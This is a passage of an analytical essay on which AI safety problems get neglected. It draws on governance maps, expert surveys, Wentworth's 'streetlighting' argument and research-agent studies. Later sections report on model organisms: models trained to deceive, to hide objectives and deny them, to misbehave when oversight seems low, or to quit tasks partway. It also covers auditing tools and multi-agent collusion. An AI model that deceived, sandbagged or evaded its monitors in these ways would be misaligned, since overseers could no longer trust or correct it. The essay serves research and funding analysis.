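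The collection also includes only documents that directly address AI. Competition law may keep an AI company from taking over a market, and pollution rules may apply to a data centre, even if neither mentions AI. The low counts for power centralization and environmental harm therefore probably understate how much law applies, though general laws may still fit AI badly.

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 prominent laws, company policies and declarations against 29 risks. A document got 0 if it didn't address a risk, 1 if it mentioned the risk, 2 if it included some provisions against it, and 3 if it also included enforcement. The average was 0.64, below the score for a mention. The documents left economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed.

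*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* relies on one person's scoring of a small sample. It counts what a document requires, not what it implies, and gives aspirational language at most one point, so it errs on the strict side, while MIT's language model errs on the generous side. Both found little coverage of economic risks, which makes it less likely that the scoring method produced the result.

### What would practical mitigations leave behind?

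Counting documents doesn't show how much danger would remain if governments and companies acted on them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT group's survey of 272 specialists, published in June 2026, bears on this question. The specialists answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, they saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own, a procedure called the Delphi method.

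Participants rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause in the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They did this once for business as usual and once for a scenario in which companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks.

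Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralization (11%). No risk fell below 5%. The table compares three of those five with two risks that dropped below 10%.

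| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that some risks stay high because of structural causes, such as competition between companies or markets that tend towards concentration. This explanation makes sense for power centralization, but competitive dynamics, the most obviously structural risk in the table, fell by more than half, the largest proportional drop of the five risks. The participants apparently expected practical measures to work quite well against a race between developers.

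The scenario may make this look easier than it is, because it assumes that governments and companies make an effort, and most of the difficulty in a race is getting rivals to do so.

The differences between risks are also less precise than they look. For power centralization, the 95% confidence interval under business as usual ran from 12.1% to 24.8%, so it would be a mistake to treat 11% and 9% as importantly different. The number of people rating a risk ranged from 34 to 163. The researchers deliberately left the mitigation scenario vague, so one participant may have imagined a treaty and another a few better filters. They didn't ask which mitigations would work or what they would cost. A large drop might mean that a risk is easy to reduce, or only that it started high.

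The participants were also specialists in AI risk, not proven forecasters, and such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The ranking of risks may so be more useful than the percentages, although specialists in some risks may have been more pessimistic than specialists in others.

The survey and the governance map use the same 24 subdomains, so their results can be put side by side. Power centralization and environmental harm are among both the five risks that stay above 10% and the five that the fewest documents cover. This overlap is weak evidence of a mismatch between risk and coverage, because two lists of five picked at random from 24 would share at least two entries about 27% of the time. Comparing the full scores for all 24 subdomains would be a much better test.

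### Where the studies agree

The studies agree most that economic and social risks are neglected. The governance map and Franklin's scoring both show little coverage of them, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) finds that labour and the environment feature much more in papers on AI ethics than in papers on AI safety. The Shallow Review offers no evidence on this because it excluded policy and indirect risk. Since researchers do study these subjects in ethics papers, much of the gap comes from what people call safety research.

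Technical research is also heavily concentrated, whether studies count agendas or papers. But one study found it concentrated in a few problems and the other in a few mostly method-based topics, so the findings agree less than they seem to. Goals that generalize badly could dominate the list of problems, and interpretability the list of topics, with little research addressing both.

Figures on loss of control could support the claim that the subject is neglected or that it's popular, depending on the source. There are 26 agendas on AI that fools its supervisors, but only 14 conference papers whose main topic is scheming and deception. General benchmarks have no questions on evading oversight, while benchmarks for agents have moderate to high coverage of autonomy and control.

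Several of the studies could also share mistakes. Four used language models to classify documents or questions, and the two MIT studies share a taxonomy, so a risk missing from its 24 subdomains would be missing from both.

### What can an empty cell mean?

An empty cell indicates neglect only if someone could do the work. Addiction to chatbots and relationships with them are a fairly good candidate for neglect. None of the papers on behavioural risk that Strauss and colleagues collected covered either subject, even though Character.ai was already facing lawsuits over teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with its bots. Researchers know how to study users, and companies have the conversation logs. But psychologists outside the 11 institutions may have been studying these subjects, so it would be worth checking their journals before funding a new programme.

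Some cells are empty because the method can't do the job, as with multiple-choice tests of self-replication. In other cases, researchers disagree about whether it can. One commenter on davidad's post doubted that anyone could formally check an AI's plans against a realistic model of the world, even in principle, because there are too many possible states. davidad replied that simplified models could still give guaranteed limits on risk, but didn't expect existing methods to scale well. If the commenter is right, more money for this work might add papers to the cell without making anyone safer.

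A cell can also be empty because its column is poorly defined. The specialists in the MIT survey rated risks to the welfare of AI systems low, but none of the ten areas of harm on the severity scale included harm to an AI. The instructions told participants to adapt the human and civil rights column, which many found difficult. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* leaves these ratings out of its figures and warns readers not to treat them as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

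A badly defined column is the easiest of these explanations to check. A second person can sort the same material under a slightly different definition, and if the cell fills up, the problem was the heading. Neglect and impossibility are harder to tell apart because researchers often don't publish failed attempts, so a cell that people tried to fill and gave up on can look the same as one that nobody has tried.

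## Why do problems without a method drop out, and is that a mistake?

People often explain an empty cell by saying that the field has no method for the problem. That can mean several things, and a funder who wanted to fill the cell would have to respond differently to each.

Some problems have no method because nobody knows how to begin. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described one in a 2022 post. He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly carry over to a very wide range of new situations but the aims its developers trained into it do not. He illustrates the difficulty with a goal far simpler than human values, which is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is only carbon atoms bonded in a regular pattern, yet he thinks people have basically no idea how to keep a highly capable AI working towards that goal. He reviewed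 other researchers' plans and concluded that most assumed the problem away or tried to get around it.

Sometimes a method exists in another discipline. Engineers can't do much about competition between AI companies, but economists and lawyers have long studied competition in other industries. Google DeepMind's team gave a similar reason for leaving structural risk out of its plan. Borrowing a method can be fairly easy. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists about areas of technical safety research, and several suggested that people who test AI models should copy experimental psychologists, who check that a test measures what it is supposed to.

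A known method can also require too much work. Security engineers know in general how to protect valuable files, including a model's weights, from theft. Doing this across a whole AI company, against a government's hackers, could take years of work on hardware, software and suppliers.

Sometimes researchers also couldn't tell whether an attempt had worked. Suppose an AI guards a painting, and the painting's owners can see it only through a camera. If the AI can hold a photograph of the painting in front of the lens, the owners can't tell whether the painting is still there. Getting a model to report what it knows, even when nobody can check the report, is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). A team could train the AI until its reports always matched the camera footage and still not know whether it had learned to report what it knows or only what the camera shows.

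One problem can have several of these obstacles. The sharp left turn is hard to start on, and it is also hard to test because nobody has a system that has been through one. Some researchers doubt that it will happen. Soares imagines one of them replying that a little cleverness during training may be enough to prevent the problem. He answers that it arises by default and fairly robustly. He allows that clever ideas might be enough, but guesses that people will need to really understand the problem first.

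### Kuhn's puzzles

*The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, describes how whole fields come to overlook problems. A mature field has what Kuhn called a paradigm, roughly the theories, tools and model solutions that its members learn from. He compared ordinary research under a paradigm to solving puzzles. Someone doing a jigsaw can assume that the pieces fit together, but the problem of curing cancer or securing a lasting peace may have no solution.

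On Kuhn's account, a paradigm helps scientists choose problems they can expect to solve. It can also cut them off from problems that matter a great deal to society, because they can't state those problems with the concepts and instruments they have. But he also thought this was one reason mature sciences advance so quickly, since their members work on problems that only their own lack of ingenuity should keep them from solving.

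Machine learning researchers usually state a problem as a dataset, a score and a previous best result to beat. Cutting the share of jailbreaks that succeed from 8% to 2% fits this form, but asking whether three rival companies could trust one another's safety tests doesn't, although someone could study that question with interviews or the history of arms control. A student who learned the field from its papers might never notice that the second question was missing.

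AI safety may be too young for Kuhn's account to fit exactly. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had hoped the field would develop a paradigm and then speed up. By December 2024, when he published *The Field of AI Alignment*, he had basically given up that hope. He thought parts of a paradigm had formed, but around problems people had chosen because they were easy.

### Alice, Bob and Carol

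Wentworth calls this "streetlighting", after the same joke about lost keys that the MIT team used for its list of mitigations. He explains it with two imaginary newcomers who have just finished computer science degrees and have a few months of funding. Alice works on ELK. She comes to understand why it is so hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate and produces some small but tangible results. He feels he is making progress, so he carries on, and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob hasn't helped with anything likely to decide whether humanity survives, but that is very hard to measure, whereas anyone can see his results.

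An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one. Each year, 60% of those on the hard problem leave because they have nothing to show, and 20% of those on the easy problem leave for other reasons. After three years, about 6 people are still working on the hard problem and 51 on the easy one, even though nobody decided that the hard problem mattered less. The numbers would be the same whether the easy problem were worthless or the best thing anyone could work on, so a headcount is poor evidence about importance. Wentworth accepts this, and notes that under his model the easy things could be the right ones to work on.

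He thinks AI companies select ideas in a similar way. In his made-up story, a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI consults two prominent safety thinkers. One believes alignment is far too difficult to be compatible with racing, while the other's views can be read, with some effort, as allowing it. The company adopts a version of the second view that is even friendlier to racing than the original. The story isn't evidence, but it's plausible that a company would prefer a research programme that doesn't require it to stop.

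Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, because he sees individual newcomers drift towards easy problems before any funder has judged them. His third character, Carol, notices that an AI which tampers with its sensors could make problems undetectable. She briefly wonders whether anyone could do without reliable sensors, sees no way to start, flinches, and goes back to something easier. She finds a reason only afterwards, perhaps that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, or that work on today's AI will produce systems able to solve the harder problem later. Wentworth reports that people in a workshop built around the puzzle game Baba Is You similarly added an assumption of their own, then insisted that the level was impossible without it.

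The selection explanation is more convincing than the flinching explanation. It requires only that people with nothing to show tend to leave, and it applies even to honest and clear-headed researchers. The flinching explanation is hard to test. Wentworth says that someone who is argued out of one rationalisation will promptly find another, so no reason a researcher gives could count as evidence against his claim. But some of Carol's reasons might be correct even though she flinched. For example, it is still an open question whether near-term systems will be able to help with harder alignment problems.

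His proposed remedy depends on the explanation about flinching. He thinks the field has recruited too many fairly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates through effective altruism student clubs. In his experience, people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist can find places to start on problems that leave others stuck. He would recruit more of them and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

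### Work that leaves no record

Alice's months on ELK would probably not appear in any survey. In 2025, the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety tried to include early and unclear work, but the reviewers admit they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning things someone could already write a paper about. They collected papers that used phrases such as "AI alignment", papers by about 120 safety researchers, and posts from two forums. They mostly left out private documents and chat groups, where people tend to discuss ideas that aren't ready to publish.

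They also moved research agendas with no public output that year to the bottom of the review, and put inactive ones in a section called the Graveyard. For most of these agendas, they first asked the people involved whether the review had missed anything. This is a reasonable way to keep a list of 70 agendas up to date, and the Graveyard at least preserves the names.

The reviewers warn that a paper's or researcher's absence from the review isn't strong evidence against their relevance, but newcomers may not read a list that way. A student choosing a project will probably pick from entries with recent papers, clear next steps and possible supervisors. Next year's review will then find more papers under those entries.

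### Importance times tractability

Scoring can push a problem down a list even when everybody agrees that it matters. Between December 2024 and March 2025, O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at or working with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research. For each area, the specialists marked from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that another $10 million in funding over two years would bring significant, measurable advances.

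The team multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. The numbers in brackets below show how many people gave a rating.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.3 |
| Evaluation methodology | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) | 17.4 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.8 |
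| Supply chain integrity | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 13.7 |
| Access control | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.1 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 11.0 |

Access control ranks well below evaluation methodology, although the specialists rated it more important. The wording of the question matters more here than the multiplication, since adding the two marks would also put access control lower (7.50 against 8.34). Suppose securing a company's models takes $60 million, and anything less leaves a hole that thieves can use. An honest specialist would then say that $10 million buys very little. Six funders with $10 million each could read that answer and all decline, although together they could have paid for the whole thing.

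O'Brien and colleagues saw this problem and reported the important but less tractable areas separately, so anyone who reads past the ranking will find them. They recommend that governments pay for security work on a larger scale, over two to five years. In the summary, they give the number of these areas as eight and describe them all as either applied security or deep understanding of models, but the results table has nine. The ninth is iterated distillation and amplification, a scheme for training AI with help from weaker AI. It may be missing from the summary because its gap between importance and tractability is 0.78, while the other eight have gaps of at least 1.00.

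The team invited 515 researchers and received 546 assessments, only about five per area. If one of the three people who gave the top-ranked area a 5 for importance had given it a 4, it would have dropped to third place. Access control would have overtaken evaluation methodology if each of its four raters had scored its tractability one point higher. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional, but even that may read too much into the results for areas with only three or four raters.

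The ranking omits the 29 areas, more than a quarter of the list, that received fewer than three ratings on either question. This was statistically sensible, but an area with few researchers would tend to get few ratings whatever its merits, because respondents chose the categories they knew about and the team recruited mainly people who had written the papers it picked as examples of each area. The team tried to correct this by contacting 45 more people in thinly covered categories. A problem on which nobody had published would have had even less chance of being rated, since there would have been no author to invite. Respondents suggested 16 research directions that were missing from the list of 105.

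The survey also covered only technical work on or around a model, and 84% of those who gave their background named machine learning or computer science as their main expertise. A funder can't use it to judge whether economists would find competition between AI companies tractable.

### Do AI research agents widen the gap?

AI agents now do a good deal of research work, and they generally do it better when they can check their results. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) explains why. An agent that writes software can run the program, see which tests fail and try again, so each round rules out some wrong answers. An agent that analyses data usually can't run the experiment that would prove it wrong, so it can produce one plausible analysis after another without getting closer to the truth.

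OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much agents speed up the company's own research. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished an estimated 23% without human help in March and 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. These figures describe tasks that somebody had already specified, and researchers presumably hand over the ones they expect an agent to complete.

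Checkability doesn't explain all of OpenAI's results. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models, even though people can test such code. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development.

Agents have done much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would answer a question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and access to powerful chips. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with almost no technical help. The original researchers then graded the results on a scale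 of 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents' failures look a lot like streetlighting. They started with ambitious hypotheses, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the first results were poor. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration and stopped after five. When AI reviewers criticised the basic design, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their money for model use unspent.

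The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer among the strongest models, although a run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the work with newer models. Three of them wrote in November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), that they see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. That post relies partly on the same study, so it isn't independent support.

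If the difference lasts, it will affect which problems people choose. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI already pushes researchers towards problems they can quantify. It calls this the McNamara fallacy, after the American defence secretary whom critics accused of running the Vietnam War by statistics. In its example, a team looking for better solid materials for batteries can easily have AI optimise how well a material conducts ions. Whether the material can be manufactured or recycled may matter just as much, but is harder to score.

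In AI safety, agents should make it much less work to build jailbreak tests or train probes. They would help less with working out whether a sharp left turn is likely. But saving that work could free people for other problems. Suppose eight of a group's ten researchers work on problems with checkable answers and two on problems without them, and agents halve the labour that the checkable work requires. If four people switch, the number working on uncheckable problems triples. If everyone stays, the group does twice as much checkable work, and the ratio of checkable to uncheckable work grows from four to one to eight to one. Wentworth's selection story suggests that most will stay, because checkable problems are the ones that yield results.

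Better automated judges could change this. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues found many of the same flaws as the human experts. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) points out that science has never had a procedure for deciding whether a hypothesis is true, and argues that automated research shouldn't wait for one. Scientists rely on replication, criticism and attempts to prove one another wrong. Safety researchers could presumably have agents do this too, for instance by attacking a proposed solution to ELK.

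Nobody seems to have measured whether agents have changed what safety researchers work on, but the Shallow Review could provide a rough check. In 2025, three of its 13 problems received 62% of the tags. If that share rises over the next few editions and the reviewers keep the same definitions, agents would be one plausible cause.

### The case for leaving a problem alone

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, gave the best-known defence of ignoring some enormous problems. In a 1986 talk called *You and Your Research*, he said that physicists at the laboratory had never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity. Any of these would have changed the world, but Hamming didn't consider them important problems because nobody had a way to attack them. He said a problem is important because "you have a reasonable attack", not because of its consequences.

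By this standard Alice did well. She spent a few months on ELK, found no way to attack it, and moved to work where she might be useful. Wentworth uses "important" differently, for problems that humanity is likely to have to solve to survive. Alice could agree with both men and think that ELK is vital but that she shouldn't work on it.

Unlike Hamming's examples, AI risk may have a deadline, and that matters a lot. Nobody suffers if physicists put off antigravity for a century. If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, it will come when AI companies build a capable enough system, whether or not anyone has found a way to work on the problem. But a deadline can also be a reason not to choose the hard problem, since someone who expects dangerous systems within five years has a good reason to avoid a project that might take 20.

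The choice between funding a hard problem and an easy one often depends on odds that nobody knows. Suppose progress on the hard problem would prevent ten times as much harm as progress on the easy one, and a grant has a 20% chance of producing progress on the easy one. The hard problem is the better bet if the same grant has more than a 2% chance of producing progress there. For a problem that nobody knows how to start on, one expert might estimate 1% and favor the easy problem, while another might estimate 3% and favor the hard one, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

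One reviewer of Wentworth's post wrote that much of what he calls streetlighting is "actually correct prioritization by tractability". The reviewer agreed that AI companies have incentives to think alignment is easy and that streetlighting is sometimes a problem, but thought most of the post came down to taste, with Wentworth liking a physicist's style of research and complaining that others prefer something else. The reviewer also said that Wentworth had some facts wrong, including the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Finally, the reviewer credited Leo Gao with the point that most work in many fields is poor while a few people do good work anyway, and argued that expecting better of alignment sets a very high standard.

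These are fair criticisms, especially of the part about what other people are thinking. But they don't show that the prioritisation is correct. Bob would publish the same papers whether he had compared ELK with debate and chosen debate for its tractability, or had simply kept doing what was rewarded.

A more sympathetic reviewer found the account of streetlighting insightful but disagreed with its premise. This reviewer thought that people with well-developed taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem. On this view, it's a mistake to define alignment as a field that exists to solve one given problem, when it could aim for a deep scientific understanding of its subject. Someone who agrees should worry less about gaps in a list of problems, because understanding may help with problems that nobody has listed. They should still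 worry about papers and grants, which can pull a curious person towards easy results just as they pull Bob.

Hamming also said that most great scientists know 10 to 20 important problems for which they are still looking for an attack, and that they drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them. He used to ask chemists at lunch what the important problems in their field were, and then why they weren't working on them. So he would probably have accepted Alice's decision to stop working on ELK, but he would have expected her to remember it. A field can sensibly have nobody working on a problem this year, but it's much harder to defend a list of methods, or a ranking, that gives the next researcher in Alice's position no way of learning that the problem exists.

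### How to tell neglect from good judgment

Records of failed attempts would help most in judging whether researchers are right to avoid a problem. If ten people had tried ELK from different starting points and written down why they stopped, a funder could see whether they met the same obstacle. If they did, avoiding the problem would look sensible. If most of them had given up in the first week, or all had made the same assumption, the problem would look neglected. Researchers currently have little reason to write such reports, which wouldn't lead to a publication or another grant, but it would be cheap for a funder to pay them for an extra month to do it.

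Funders could test how much of the drift towards easy work comes from their own rules. They could give some researchers three years of funding for a hard problem without requiring papers, and compare them with researchers on ordinary grants. If both groups left the problem at the same rate, lack of traction would be the likely reason. If the researchers with three-year funding stayed and some began to make progress, ordinary grants had probably been pushing people out too early. Staying alone wouldn't show this, since people can spend three funded years on a problem without making progress.

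When work seems too expensive, a survey could ask specialists to rate it at several budgets. The specialists who gave access control 2.75 for $10 million might give it 4.5 for $100 million. That would suggest it is worth funding for a government but not for a small foundation. If the score barely changed, more money probably wouldn't help.

Asking people outside the field would show whether another discipline already has the missing method. O'Brien and colleagues could put the same questions about competition or dependence on chatbots to economists and psychologists. A similar comparison could test Wentworth's claim about physicists. Physicists and machine learning graduates could each spend a month on the same hard problem and write up their best approach, and judges could rate the proposals without knowing who wrote them. A promising approach may still fail, so the judges would need to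 check a year or two later which ones had led to progress.

Problems that lack any test of success are the hardest to judge, because a good attempt and a bad one can look alike. Researchers can sometimes create a test by having one team train a model to have a hidden ability and another team, which doesn't know what the ability is, try to find it. Respondents to the IAPS survey suggested exercises of this kind. If several good teams kept failing to find the hidden abilities, a funder would have some evidence that current methods are inadequate. But one respondent cautioned that finding an ability someone already suspects may be much easier than finding one that nobody has thought of.

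## Do neglected problems return once someone finds a method?

In 2024, when three researchers at IAPS studied what the leading AI companies were publishing, exercises where one team hides a flaw in a model and another looks for it were rare. By late 2026, researchers were releasing models with hidden flaws by the dozen. Research on groups of AI agents has grown too. The 2024 study made a forecast about both areas, so they offer a small test of whether a neglected problem comes back once someone finds a way to work on it.

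### Eighty papers and a forecast

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams counted papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They checked the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers whose first author worked at one of the three. They kept 80 papers on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. After reading earlier research agendas and consulting experts, they chose 11 categories and put each paper in the one that fitted best.

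Companies don't publish everything, so Delaney and colleagues also considered what a company could gain from each kind of research, such as a better reputation, help complying with regulations or more useful products. They used these incentives to predict which categories companies would take up.

| Category | Papers | Share | Forecast for company research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | No large decline |
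| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | No large decline |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | No large decline |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | No large decline |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Some increase |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Some increase |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | No strong new incentive |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | Some increase |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | No strong new incentive |
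| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | No strong new incentive |
| Control | 0 | 0% | Some increase |

The largest category also helps companies sell products, since training on people's ratings makes a chatbot much more helpful. Model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it, looked like a poor investment. News that a company was building deceptive AI on purpose might alarm people or encourage regulation. If the company's product later caused harm, its own research might also help prove negligence.

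The difficulty with multi-agent safety was that when several companies' systems interact and something goes wrong, it may be unclear who is responsible, so no single company has much reason to prevent such failures. Safety by design means finding different ways to build AI that would be safer from the start, which could take longer than most companies are willing to wait.

Delaney and colleagues thought these three areas might progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or universities supported them. But they noted that Anthropic's researchers, who had pioneered model organisms, might continue that work anyway, and that DeepMind was already doing multi-agent work that the search had missed. The forecast covered only companies, so growth elsewhere wouldn't contradict it.

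### Planting a flaw on purpose

Deception is hard to study in ordinary models because a model that deceives well looks honest. If researchers plant the deception themselves, they know it is there and can check whether a detector finds it or a safety technique removes it. These deliberately deceptive models are called model organisms, a term from biology, where scientists experiment on mice when experiments on people would be too difficult or dangerous. In an early example that Delaney and colleagues cite, models trained to be deceptive generally stayed deceptive after safety training.

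In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after being trained on 6,000 examples of code with security holes, gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers had not intended this effect, called emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly.

Other researchers soon produced the same effect in smaller models, some trained on bad medical advice and others on risky financial advice, so more groups could study it. Arb Research, which produces the Shallow Review, listed emergent misalignment as a new agenda in 2025 and found 17 outputs, mostly papers and posts. People had worried for years that training might accidentally give a model bad aims, and they could now make something similar happen in an afternoon and test ways to prevent it.

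The following month, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed.

Testing on a single model can't show which search techniques work in general, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. For every behaviour, the team trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on invented documents that described it. The models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the team also trained them not to, again using two methods.

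An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With only ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many different passages of plain text, which the tested model continued outside the usual chat format.

The results behind this average varied widely. On models trained with invented documents, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. On models trained with conversations, it helped much less, and the benefit largely disappeared after the stronger form of secrecy training. Sparse autoencoders, the interpretability technique that Google DeepMind's team had cut back on, helped little on any type of model.

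Researchers also use model organisms to check whether a proposed remedy backfires. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tests training that makes a model's behaviour more consistent. It uses organisms with four kinds of flaw, including emergent misalignment and a tendency to agree with users who are wrong. As the title indicates, such training can make bad behaviour harder to remove.

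The experimental designs have improved as well. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) pairs each of five flawed models with a control that learned good answers to the same prompts. The flawed models misbehave only when their instructions suggest that oversight is low. One of them completes between 25% and 60% of a list of tasks and then stops.

The forecast about model organisms was therefore partly wrong. Anthropic's continued interest fits the forecast's hedge, but OpenAI also published a study of emergent misalignment in 2025, so Anthropic wasn't the only company working on the subject. Delaney and colleagues may still have been right about the incentives, because companies sometimes publish research that doesn't obviously benefit them, and a result this surprising is hard to ignore.

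### Why newer counts barely show this

Someone who looked only at counts of conference papers would think model organisms had not caught on. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to sort the 55,794 papers accepted at three large machine learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026, and identified 2,328 as safety papers. The table compares some of the paper's categories with the 2024 baseline. "Human feedback" combines alignment training and scalable oversight, and "robustness" combines adversarial robustness and red-teaming.

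| Category | Company papers, 2022–2024 (of 80) | Conference papers, 2019–2026 (of 2,328) |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 (39%) | 621 (27%) |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | 657 (28%) |
| Robustness | 10 (13%) | 584 (25%) |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 45 (1.9%) |
| Control | 0 | 9 (0.4%) |
| Model organisms | 1 (1.3%) | 5 (0.2%) |

Besides the difference in dates, the left column covers three companies, while the right covers everyone who got a paper into these conferences. The right column also includes the years before 2024, so it can't show how fast any category has grown since the baseline.

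Silva found 3 papers on model organisms and 19 on multi-agent safety in a sample of similar size. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the two counts draw on three of the same conferences and both rely on language models from DeepSeek.

The low figures for model organisms are probably largely due to giving each paper only one main category, which may also have made Silva's count understate work on scheming. When model organisms were new, a paper could be about the idea itself. As they become a routine way to test detectors and interpretability tools, fewer papers will be about them, even if many more use them.

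Much of the work also appears outside conferences. For *How much of AI labs' research is safety?*, Finke counted posts on the research pages of Anthropic and OpenAI. A reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, including a replication of a model organism from its auditing exercise. Strauss and colleagues came closer to updating the baseline, using some of the same data and adding papers up to March 2025. They found that company research was increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing. But they used different categories, so their results can't show whether the baseline's empty categories have since gained papers.

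### From one agent to many

The Flash Crash, the best-known multi-agent failure, happened in 2010, long before most safety researchers took an interest in such failures. Delaney and colleagues also mention signs that fairly simple pricing programs had colluded on fuel. Collusion matters for other safety work too, since many plans for supervising advanced AI rely on one model to report another's bad behaviour.

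Researchers had test environments well before most lists included the subject. In 2021, DeepMind released Melting Pot, a collection of small simulated worlds for testing whether agents can get along with unfamiliar partners. The 2024 count missed papers on it such as "Melting Pot 2.0", which contained none of the search terms. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the zero in the baseline was partly a fault of the search.

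GovSim, an environment from 2024, did something similar for language models. The models share a resource, such as the fish in a lake, and have to agree on how much each may take. If they take too much, the fish die out. In the first experiments, even the best model kept the resource from running out in fewer than 54% of runs. Current models may do much better, but the environment gave researchers a failure they could measure and try to fix.

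In February 2025, Lewis Hammond and many colleagues published a fuller taxonomy, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. It describes three ways for a group of agents to fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, as when two self-driving cars swerve into each other. Agents with different goals may fight when a compromise would suit them all better. And agents may cooperate when people need them to compete, as in price-fixing. The paper also lists seven factors that make such failures more likely, including feedback loops and agents' inability to make promises that others can trust.

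Later that year, the Shallow Review added a top-level heading called "Multi-agent First". Arb Research lists six agendas under it, with 62 outputs. The change from zero is smaller than it looks, because only 24 of the outputs belong to the two agendas on aligning multiple AIs. Another 25 concern whose values AI should follow and how it should fit into human practices and agreements, and the remaining 13 are about aligning things larger or smaller than a single AI, such as markets.

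Some of the apparent growth also comes from a more thorough search. The review had about 300 links in 2024 and about 800 in 2025. Arb Research attributes the increase both to looking harder and to growth in the field. Work previously listed under game theory or AI ethics can also be moved to a new heading, which makes the area look larger even if researchers are doing no more of that work.

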